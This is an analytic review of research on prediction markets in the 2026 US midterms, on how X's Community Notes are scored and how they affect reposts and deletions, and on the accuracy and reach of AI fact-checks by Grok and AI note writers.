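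Nechepurenko emphasizes another of Clinton and Huang's findings, that Polymarket, the most prominent platform, was the least accurate. It had 67% of its markets pointing to the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 93% on PredictIt. But Polymarket offered more bets on unusual questions, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for this, Polymarket and Kalshi no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

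### The 2026 midterms

By 2026, far more people could see the odds. CNN had made Kalshi its official prediction-market partner, and its commentators used Kalshi's figures in a segment called "The Odds". Motta and Ralston (2026), in *Coming to an election near you*, warn that candidates could bet on themselves to look stronger, attract better coverage and so win over voters. Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, reports similar fears about rich partisans, and fears that voters who see long odds against their candidate will stay at home. These effects are plausible, but neither article reports a measured effect on votes, donations or endorsements.

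Kalshi responds that other traders quickly correct a false price. The company says that one trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor of Los Angeles, and moved the odds for only nine seconds. That is Kalshi's own figure for a single market. Good Authority notes that markets with less money in them are easier to manipulate, and this probably includes the markets on many local races.

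In August 2026, a 21-year-old man invented a polling company, Median Strategies, and published fake polls for the Los Angeles mayoral race and for elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the figures as real. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared the Los Angeles poll on social media because it favoured her. Many people suspected a betting scheme, but Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that Kalshi found no bets by the man on those races and that he did not appear to have a Polymarket account. He called the polls a social experiment.

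Kalshi said its markets "barely reacted at all". If so, the fake polls influenced reporters and a candidate more than they influenced traders. Their effect on voters is unknown.

The same summer, David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, although polls and Kalshi's odds had both suggested he had little chance. His win shows that long odds don't guarantee defeat, but they may still have reduced his votes or donations. One result can't show whether they did, just as Clinton's defeat in 2016 can't show that confident forecasts kept Democrats at home.

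Odds may also affect whether people accept a result. When Pratt failed to reach the Los Angeles runoff in June, online influencers alleged fraud and cited as evidence the odds that had favoured him. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey in which more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in an election if its result differed from the odds. Respondents were reacting to an imagined result, so the survey may overstate how many people would lose confidence after a real one.

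In 2023, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, barred Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress, partly because it feared for the integrity of elections. Kalshi sued. In September 2024, a federal judge ruled that the contracts involved neither "gaming" nor unlawful activity in the sense the law required, so the judge did not have to decide whether odds influence voters. An appeals court then let trading go ahead while the commission appealed, because the commission had not shown that harm was likely.

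The court ruled on the evidence the commission had offered and left open whether better evidence could show harm. The commission dropped its appeal after Trump returned to office. Democracy Docket notes that Trump's son Donald Trump Jr. advises both Kalshi and Polymarket.

In Wisconsin, it is a felony to vote in an election after betting on its outcome. When state officials reminded voters of this before the midterms, the prediction market Kalshi accused them of "active voter suppression". Rick Hasen, an election law expert, disagreed, saying that nobody has a constitutional right to bet on elections. If the law keeps bettors from voting, a prediction market could lower turnout even if nobody believed its odds.

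## How fact-check labels and Community Notes affect posts

The best evidence on how published fact-checks affect the sharing and deletion of posts comes from X, which releases the notes its users write and the ratings other users give them.

People submitted all Community Notes until July 2025, when X began accepting notes from AI systems as well. People rate the notes, but an algorithm decides which ones the public sees.

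### How a note reaches the public

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months on X and a clean record. They can propose a note on any post. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), while the note stays hidden from everyone else.

If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp could decide what appeared. It instead fits a model to all the ratings at once:

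predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a starting level for all ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u usually is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model estimates from who has agreed with whom in the past. Their product is high when the note suits the rater's side. The last term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms, and X requires it to be at least 0.40. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the programme's original name, used the same threshold.

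Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and 20 are at −1. After adjusting for how generously they usually rate, the larger group rates a note 0.6 higher than expected and the smaller group rates it 0.2 lower. The average is 0.44, which would be enough to show the note. But the model solves i_n + f_n = 0.6 and i_n − f_n = −0.2, which makes i_n only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. If both groups had rated it 0.45 higher than expected, i_n would have been 0.45.

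The example leaves out a penalty that pulls i_n towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings of zero. A note whose adjusted ratings average 0.6 needs 18 ratings to pass, and one averaging 0.5 needs 36. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the model, about a third of the notes that met every other condition had a high enough average but too few ratings. In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Even so, X published only about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256).

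The algorithm's verdict is that a note is helpful, not that it is true. Agreement between people who usually disagree is a reasonable sign of accuracy, and Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But the rule keeps an accurate note hidden if one side dislikes it, and can let through an inaccurate note that both sides like. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for the company's platforms. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that in some countries majority groups could agree on a misleading note at the expense of a minority.

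### Sharing after a note appears

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how far the post would have spread without it. The two main studies base their estimates on posts with a proposed note that never appeared.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each post that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts without visible notes that closely matched its growth in views, replies, likes and reposts until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their controls. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour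 earlier and found no effect during that hour.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) analyzed 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched each post that had a visible note with one that didn't but had a similar author and content. They compared how reposting changed within each pair, from the four hours before the note to the twelve hours after it. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction was 36.3% in the first hour and 67.4% in the twelfth.

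Most of the gap between 46.1% and 61.2% seems to come from the studies covering different periods. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%. In an earlier version of their paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first two months to about 70% after 21 months. Follow-up time may also contribute to the gap, since one study tracked posts for 12 hours after the note and the other for 48.

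The two methods give similar results for the same months, which is reassuring, but they share a possible weakness. Posts whose notes fail to win agreement may be less clearly wrong, and might keep spreading for that reason. Slaughter and colleagues addressed this by limiting their comparison group to posts whose hidden notes had scored well, and their conclusions hardly changed.

X's own experiment found that people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Total reposts can fall by more than this because the effect compounds as a post passes from person to person. If 30% fewer people repost at each step, the third step will have about 66% fewer reposts. Consistent with this, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened the chains of reposts, even among posts that grew by the same amount. Chuai and colleagues found that reposts fell by 68.2% among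 people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among those who had.

Chuai and colleagues also report that X's recommendation algorithm does not demote posts for having notes, so they attribute the fall to readers' choices. The effect of labels on other platforms can be harder to assess. Meta claimed that sharing fell by about 80% after professional fact-checkers found a post false, but it also showed such posts to fewer people. Its labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by only about 8%.

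### Most reposts come before the note

Slaughter and colleagues found that a note reduced reposts by 46.1% after it appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared. Without a note, the average post would have had 2,234 reposts. About 1,670 of these came before the note, and the note prevented 259 of the remaining 560 or so.

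The same calculation for faster and slower notes shows how quickly the opportunity passes.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Reposts still to come | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

Posts that got quick notes may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Posts whose notes took longest to appear gained 13.6% more views and 27% more replies than expected afterward. Notes may sometimes draw attention to posts that people had stopped reading.

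In Chuai and colleagues' data, half of the reposts that posts received in their first 36 hours came within about six hours. The median note took 18.1 hours to appear, and the average was 62.9 hours because some took much longer. The average post therefore lost only 14.9% of its total reposts. Across all posts combined, reposts fell by about 19% (430 out of 2,222 per post), which implies that widely shared posts lost a larger proportion. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes would have prevented 52.3% of all reposts if each note had appeared two hours after its post.

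X could publish notes sooner by requiring fewer ratings, but it would then make more mistakes. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes X has already published. On past data, the rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, and it published the notes X had also chosen earlier, by a median of 0.9 hours. Among raters whom X had asked to judge notes at random, 85.8% of the ratings for the extra notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's own selection.

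Many false posts never get a visible note. In a sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, described in ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), only 10% received a note, which took an average of 46 hours to appear. If notes appeared on a tenth of all false posts and cut their reposts by 14.9%, total reposts of false posts would fall by about 1.5%, assuming that posts with and without notes were equally popular.

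### What corrected authors do

Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes had helpfulness scores just above 0.40, the threshold for display, with posts whose notes scored just below it. The two sets of notes are very similar, but only those above the threshold appear. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts just above the threshold. The researchers could not compare deletions before and after a note appeared, because X's data show whether a post is gone but not when its author deleted it.

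The 94.3% increase is in the odds of deletion, not in the share of posts deleted. In the 2024 version of the study, authors deleted 9.8% of the posts without a visible note. Raising those odds by 94.3% would bring the share to about 17.4%. The researchers found no similar increase in posts that disappeared because X suspended an account or the author made it private. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a separate study that found a smaller effect, with authors 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public.

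Users who delete a post don't necessarily become more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, or would have appeared. After a first correction, users' total posting changed by −0.1% compared with users whose notes stayed hidden, with a margin of error of less than three points. The number of misleading posts, as classified by a GPT model, didn't change significantly either.

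But the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts the model had scored as most misleading posted 10.2% more after a correction. Weaker evidence suggested that they also wrote 8.3% more misleading posts. Perhaps they resented the correction, or enjoyed the attention. The researchers tested 14 characteristics of the accounts, and only this one clearly predicted a different response, even after they adjusted for the number of tests.

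### Effects on other posts

If people expect fact-checkers to label false headlines, they may take a missing label as a sign that a headline is true. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the *implied truth effect* in a 2020 paper. In their experiments, people who saw warnings on some false headlines found the other false headlines slightly more believable than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, presumably because people no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. X could not easily do the same, because it does not display notes that confirm a post.

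The effect should be weaker when labels are rare. Suppose half of all posts are false and a tenth of the false ones get a note. A post without a note then has about a 53% chance of being true, so a sensible reader would trust it only slightly more. If nine-tenths of the false posts got notes, the chance would be 91%.

Even a slight increase in trust in posts without notes could matter, because there are so many of them. Suppose 100 false posts would each be shared 100 times, and notes on ten of them halve their sharing. The notes prevent 500 shares, but if people share the other 90 posts just 5% more, that adds back 450.

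Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether readers trust posts without visible notes more because other posts have them. If readers do, the comparison would overstate what a note achieves, because all the comparison posts lacked visible notes.

Fact-checks may also make people doubt things that are true. In a 2024 study, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks and other measures against misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in both false and true claims. How much this matters depends on the mix of true and false claims people usually read. Suppose someone sees 95 true claims and five false ones, and fact-checks make them ten percentage points less likely to believe each false claim and two points less likely to believe each true one. On average, they would believe 0.5 fewer false claims and 1.9 fewer true ones.

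Some researchers prefer to judge such measures by discernment, the gap between belief in true and false claims. The hypothetical fact-checks widen that gap by eight points, so they succeed by this standard. Discernment is a sensible test of whether people have become better judges, but it doesn't show how many true claims they now reject.

Notes that explain what is wrong with a post might cause less general doubt than a bare warning, because the explanation applies only to that post. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Participants trusted notes with explanations more than simple flags, whether the flags came from experts or other users, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts. Including an explanation seemed to matter more than who had written the fact-check. *Trust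 the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims about homelessness as much as expert ones did. Neither result rules out a gradual loss of trust in true news.

A 2025 study by Chuai and three colleagues found that Community Notes provoked moral outrage in replies to the posts they corrected. Since notes also reduce the number of replies, a corrected post may get fewer but angrier replies.

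### How a note changes its own ratings

A note keeps receiving ratings after it is displayed, and X updates its score until the note is two weeks old. Publishing the verdict "helpful" can therefore change whether it remains correct, which makes it more like a judgment about a firm's credit than one about a past event.

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 43,782 notes that reached the public and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for the others.

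Most ratings given after a note appeared were favourable. However, people who usually agreed with the note's writer became more positive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative, and a note needs support from both sides. When the researchers reran the scoring model without the later ratings from the writer's usual opponents, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. In these cases, publishing the verdict brought in the ratings that overturned it.

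Some notes would lose their status even if nobody reacted to seeing them. A note appears when its score reaches the threshold, sometimes after a lucky run of favourable ratings, and the score may then fall back. New raters may also spot mistakes in the note. Chuai and colleagues think polarised rating is a more likely explanation than poor notes, but they can't distinguish honest disagreement from organised attacks.

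At least some users do organize attacks on notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy posted by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note became public after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its public status about a day later.

Rewards for raters can instead make an expected verdict self-fulfilling. In September 2022, X introduced a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. Contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to guess the verdict instead of reporting their own view. If enough of them make the same guess and rate accordingly, the note gets the status they expected.

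*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Community Notes ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and existing raters shifted more than newcomers did. This fits the theory, but X began showing notes to the general public only five days after that date, so raters may have changed their behaviour because they suddenly had a much larger audience.

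These reactions can also affect other notes, because X refits the model every hour and uses each person's past ratings to estimate their viewpoint and how generously they rate. The reactions also make proposed improvements harder to test. Laprevotte tested a new publishing rule on ratings given under X's existing rule, and acknowledges that such a trial can't measure how publishing a note changes its ratings. If the new rule had published a note that X kept hidden, the note might have attracted hostile ratings that don't appear in the data.

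## Fact-checks issued in public by AI

Most people who share a post on X do so before a Community Note appears on it. AI can check a post within a minute, and X now uses it to do so in two ways. Its chatbot, Grok, replies in public to anyone who asks whether a post is true. AI note writers draft Community Notes, which appear under a post only if human raters approve them.

### From a question to a public verdict

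X users have been able to bring Grok into public conversations since March 2025. Someone who doubts a post writes "@grok is this true?" beneath it, and Grok's answer appears below the question without human review. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) measured a median wait of 59 seconds in early 2026. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account on X.

A Community Note takes longer to appear than a reply from Grok. X announced its program for AI note writers in July 2025 and accepted the first one that September. It sorts posts into feeds for these writers according to how many people seem to doubt each post. X counts both formal requests for a note and replies such as "@grok is this true?", so asking Grok about a post can also put it in the queue for a note.

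*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer, which X's team built. A model first predicts whether a post will receive a note that raters will find helpful. If that seems likely enough, two versions of Grok research the post and may each draft a note, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. Human raters then judge the remaining notes under the same rules as notes written by people. If a note's early ratings are poor, the system deletes it.

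The table follows the posts in X's largest feed from 2 to 29 June 2026.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first prediction | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Had a note displayed | 946 |

About one post in 720 got a displayed note this way, though others may have got one later, after more people had questioned them.

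The first prediction can help make itself true, because rejecting a post leaves one fewer possible author for its note. In this feed, the model rejected about a quarter of the posts for which people wrote helpful notes. Those notes go into the data for later versions of the model, so they can correct some of its mistakes. If people stopped writing notes, wrongly rejected posts would appear to have been rejected correctly, as loan applicants do when a faulty score excludes them.

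### How accurate Grok's verdicts are

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots. A later version of the study gives the number of requests as 1,555,275. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

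On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the later version of the study, which uses 188 posts, Wack and Warren report 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok-3 therefore agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did.

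The professionals disagree so much that their ratings are only a rough test of the AI's accuracy. Stronger evidence of error is that Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts that both rated was at least 6.8%.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts they analysed and judged 51.4% of these true. People choose which posts to question and the verdicts are Grok's own, so this figure doesn't estimate how much of X is true. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, though two AI systems may make the same mistakes. Only 30.4% of Grok's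 answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often had no easy way to check them.

Grok's "true" verdicts matter because people on X rarely see accurate posts confirmed anywhere else. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them because, under its scoring code, only notes that call a post misleading are eligible. Raters marked the confirming notes helpful more often than the critical ones (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). Professional fact-checkers also concentrate on falsehoods, and only about 8% of their verdicts are "true". Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate post may therefore find no correction except Grok's.

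### How people respond to an AI verdict

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment showing that AI fact-checks can do harm. When ChatGPT wrongly marked a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw ChatGPT's, one could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and one saw fact-checks by people.

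But when Renault and colleagues later ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

The two findings are consistent if people tend to follow the verdict whether or not it is right. Suppose each verdict moves beliefs ten points toward its conclusion. If 80% of verdicts are correct, beliefs become six points more accurate on average, because correct verdicts add eight points and wrong ones subtract two. If 60% are correct, the gain is only two points, and at 50% there is no gain.

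Newer systems can search the web, which should raise the share of correct verdicts, but they still make mistakes. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that the most promising approach is to give the models a database of checked evidence. Most of the claims in that test were old, and the models might do worse on breaking news. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about false stories before and after publishing its own corrections. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models later used Full Fact's work to give the right answer about some AI-generated images of Earth, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. Some AI fact-checks are therefore accurate because people checked the claim first.

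Readers' reactions to a fact-check can also depend on which company's AI produced it, even when the wording is the same. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but naming Perplexity caused no such split.

People may also be less likely to attack somewho posts a correction if it comes from an AI. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections had attracted a personal attack, compared with none of those involving Grok. However, the Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which gives an angry reader less to attack than a direct contradiction.

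### Who sees Grok's answers

Most of Grok's replies reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, in which 17.8% of the users wanted Grok to verify something. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

Grok's speed also helps less than it seems to, because people are slow to ask. The median request for verification came six hours after the post appeared. In earlier research by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, posts with notes had received about half of their first 36 hours' reposts by then. If the posts that people ask Grok about spread at a similar pace, the typical answer arrives after about half of those reposts have happened.

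Even so, among the posts in Bobek and colleagues' data that eventually received a helpful note, users had called on Grok first in 85.7% of cases. But only 4.9% of all the posts received any note, displayed or not. In Wack and Warren's sample, which includes only requests for verification, 15.6% of posts had a note and 3.3% had a displayed one. Displayed notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. So for most questioned posts, the public could see Grok's reply but no note.

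Bobek and colleagues also found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note, once they allowed for the posts' popularity and other differences. That may no longer be true, since X now uses such questions to choose posts for AI note writers.

### How raters judge notes written by AI

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute think tank, Purnell (2026) counted 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them and 8.9% of notes by people. Among notes that reached a final verdict of helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were rated helpful.

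These comparisons are biased in favor of the AI writers. All of the AI notes labeled a post misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes confirmed a post, and X never displays confirming notes. Without them, the display rate for human notes rises from 8.9% to about 10.9%. Raters can still reject confirming notes, so including them also lowers the human success rate, reported as 68.5%.

AI writers also work on different posts than human writers do, so Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and a GPT model then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

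This time X displayed a larger share of the human notes (18.02%) than of the AI notes (13.07%). The human rate is about twice the one in Purnell's data, which suggests that any note has a good chance of being displayed on the posts available to AI writers.

However, the AI notes were at a disadvantage. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's scoring penalizes notes with few ratings. If the penalty works like nine extra ratings of zero, a note whose adjusted ratings averaged 0.5 would score 0.425 with 51 ratings, high enough for X to display it, but 0.355 with 22, too low to be displayed.

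To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). The advantage was largest among politically moderate raters and shrank towards both extremes. The evidence suggests that raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but not that they like them twice as much.

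Notes that AI drafts and people help revise have been less successful so far. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions improved the drafts, but only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main problem seems to be too few raters. The median collaborative note had five, and most people who rated a first version did not return to rate the second. About three-quarters of the posts had no other kind of note, so they may also have been harder cases.

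### Approval and accuracy

A helpful rating is only indirect evidence that a note is true. A 2024 study found nearly all notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but it covered only that subject and was done before X had AI note writers.

Raters cited errors about equally often for both kinds of note. In Purnell's data, 31.9% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes gave "incorrect" as a reason, compared with 31.6% for human notes. The clearest difference against AI notes was that raters more often thought them unnecessary (50.6% against 42.4%). Li and Bakker also found that their system wrote unnecessary notes, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

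X's rewards for approved notes could weaken the link between approval and truth. X lets an AI writer with a net success rate of 10% submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% submit 500. Miller and colleagues also trained one of their models on what raters had found helpful. Checking facts is one way to win approval, and their system does compare pictures in a post with those in the sources it cites. But a neutral tone and a long list of respectable links can also win approval, even if the links do not support the claim. A low rejection rate is little reassurance, because the system deletes many unpopular notes before raters can formally reject them.

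Human approval stopped some obvious mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI drafts that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, which raters kept off the site. It also describes a draft that became a public verdict without approval. In October 2025, an AI writer drafted a note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the false claim and later deleted it.

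### Whether AI has displaced volunteers

People may see less reason to write a note if they can get an answer from Grok in a minute. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used activity in the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the next three months. Renault and colleagues also noticed a large fall in notes and suggested that chatbots may be replacing them, but said their data did not show a causal effect.

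The projection doesn't prove one either. Grok became available to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group without it, and three months is a short time to judge a trend. Those months also included a presidential inauguration, which may have made contributors unusually busy. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the number of people writing notes had already levelled off at about 40,000 a month in the second half of 2024, before Grok arrived. Grok may have drawn volunteers away, but the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish its effect from a decline that would have happened anyway.

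AI note writers could displace people too. Purnell thinks they have not, because human volunteers wrote more notes in February 2026 (69,401) than in September 2025 (59,880). In those months, though, AI wrote at most about an eighth of all notes. Indicator reports that by May, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of publicly visible notes.

Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that helpful notes per day grew by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined. X's own AI writer produced 52% of helpful notes in June 2026. If it still had that share in September, everyone else, including the other AI writers, produced about 89 helpful notes for every 100 that people alone had produced a year earlier. People may have written just as many notes and had fewer of them approved, but their contribution to what the public sees has probably shrunk.

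Miller and colleagues also report that, among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI. They take this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write their own. The AI note is a clear gain for posts that nobody would otherwise have noted. But if a contributor would have written a note and didn't because an AI had already written one, the AI note displaced a human one, even if it saved the contributor some work.

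### Effects on sharing

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether a post spreads less after Grok replies to it. Bobek and colleagues counted views and reposts of Grok's own replies, not later reposts of the posts Grok was replying to. Wack and Warren studied verdicts and notes, and Renault and colleagues measured beliefs in their experiment. The closest evidence is from an experiment, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), that randomly attached different kinds of fact-check to fictional posts. It suggests that AI fact-checks may be especially effective at reducing Republicans' engagement with misinformation, but its participants were not sharing real posts with their own followers.

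An AI-written note probably affects sharing about as much as a human-written one, if it is as persuasive and appears as soon. Both are displayed under the post in the same way. X identifies a note as AI-written on the rating form and on the note's own page, which many readers will never open. This is still a guess, because the large studies of notes and reposts used data from before X had AI writers, and De and colleagues leave the effect of collaborative notes on engagement to future research.

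The same guess would be unsafe for Grok, because most readers of a post never see Grok's answer. The median reply has 44 viewers. If 1% of people who see a post repost it, a reply that persuaded all 44 not to would prevent less than half a repost on average. A few replies under famous posts have far larger audiences and could matter much more.

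## Separating a system's influence from its accuracy

A forecaster with a good record may have foreseen events or helped to cause them. In a hypothetical example, a newspaper's AI system gives each of 2,000 firms a 30% chance of failing within a year. The newspaper publishes the forecasts for 1,000 firms chosen at random. It records the other 1,000 forecasts but keeps them secret.

By the end of the year, 300 of the 1,000 firms with published forecasts have failed, as have 200 of the 1,000 others. Readers see a 30% failure rate after forecasts of 30%, which is perfect calibration. But the failure rate without publication was only 20%, so publication added ten percentage points. If 300 of the other firms had also failed, readers would have seen the same record, but the forecasts would have been accurate without publication affecting the outcome.

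Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, but chance could still account for part of the gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about four points. Publication probably added between 6 and 14 points. The newspaper would need about 28,000 firms in total to reduce the margin to one point.

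The experiment compares only the baseline with g(0.30), so the rest of the reaction function remains unknown. To learn g(0.10), the newspaper would have to print 10% for some firms that its system rates at 30%, which would mislead readers. The average difference of ten points could also hide opposite reactions, for example if lenders abandoned small firms and rescued large ones.

### Choices that people believed an AI had predicted

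*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted they will take both. The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Even so, 41% of participants in the first experiment took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents.

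In the last experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The prediction was always "only Box B" for about half of them and always "both" for the rest. The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

Nearly all of the rise came from people for whom the prediction was always "both". By the last round, 69.4% of them were taking both boxes. This is unsurprising, since Box B was always empty for them and anyone who took it alone got nothing. They might have learned to take both boxes from any box that was always empty, and the experiment had no comparison group without an AI to test this.

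Believing in the AI may even have made a fixed prediction of "both" less accurate. In an earlier experiment, 84.7% of people facing a random generator took both boxes, so that prediction would have been right more often for them. The results show that an arbitrary prediction can become more accurate as people adapt to its consequences, but they are weaker evidence that belief in AI causes the increase.

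No algorithm predicted anything in these experiments, and participants could not see the current prediction when they chose, whereas a newspaper's readers see the forecast before they act. Predictions attributed to human experts also had the effect. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations such as a job search, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice 10.6% of the time if nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% if an AI had, and 36.6% if a human expert had.

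### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Publishers rarely withhold verdicts at random, but many use a cutoff to turn a continuous score into a label. Researchers can compare cases just above and just below that cutoff, as one of the Community Notes studies did to measure deletions.

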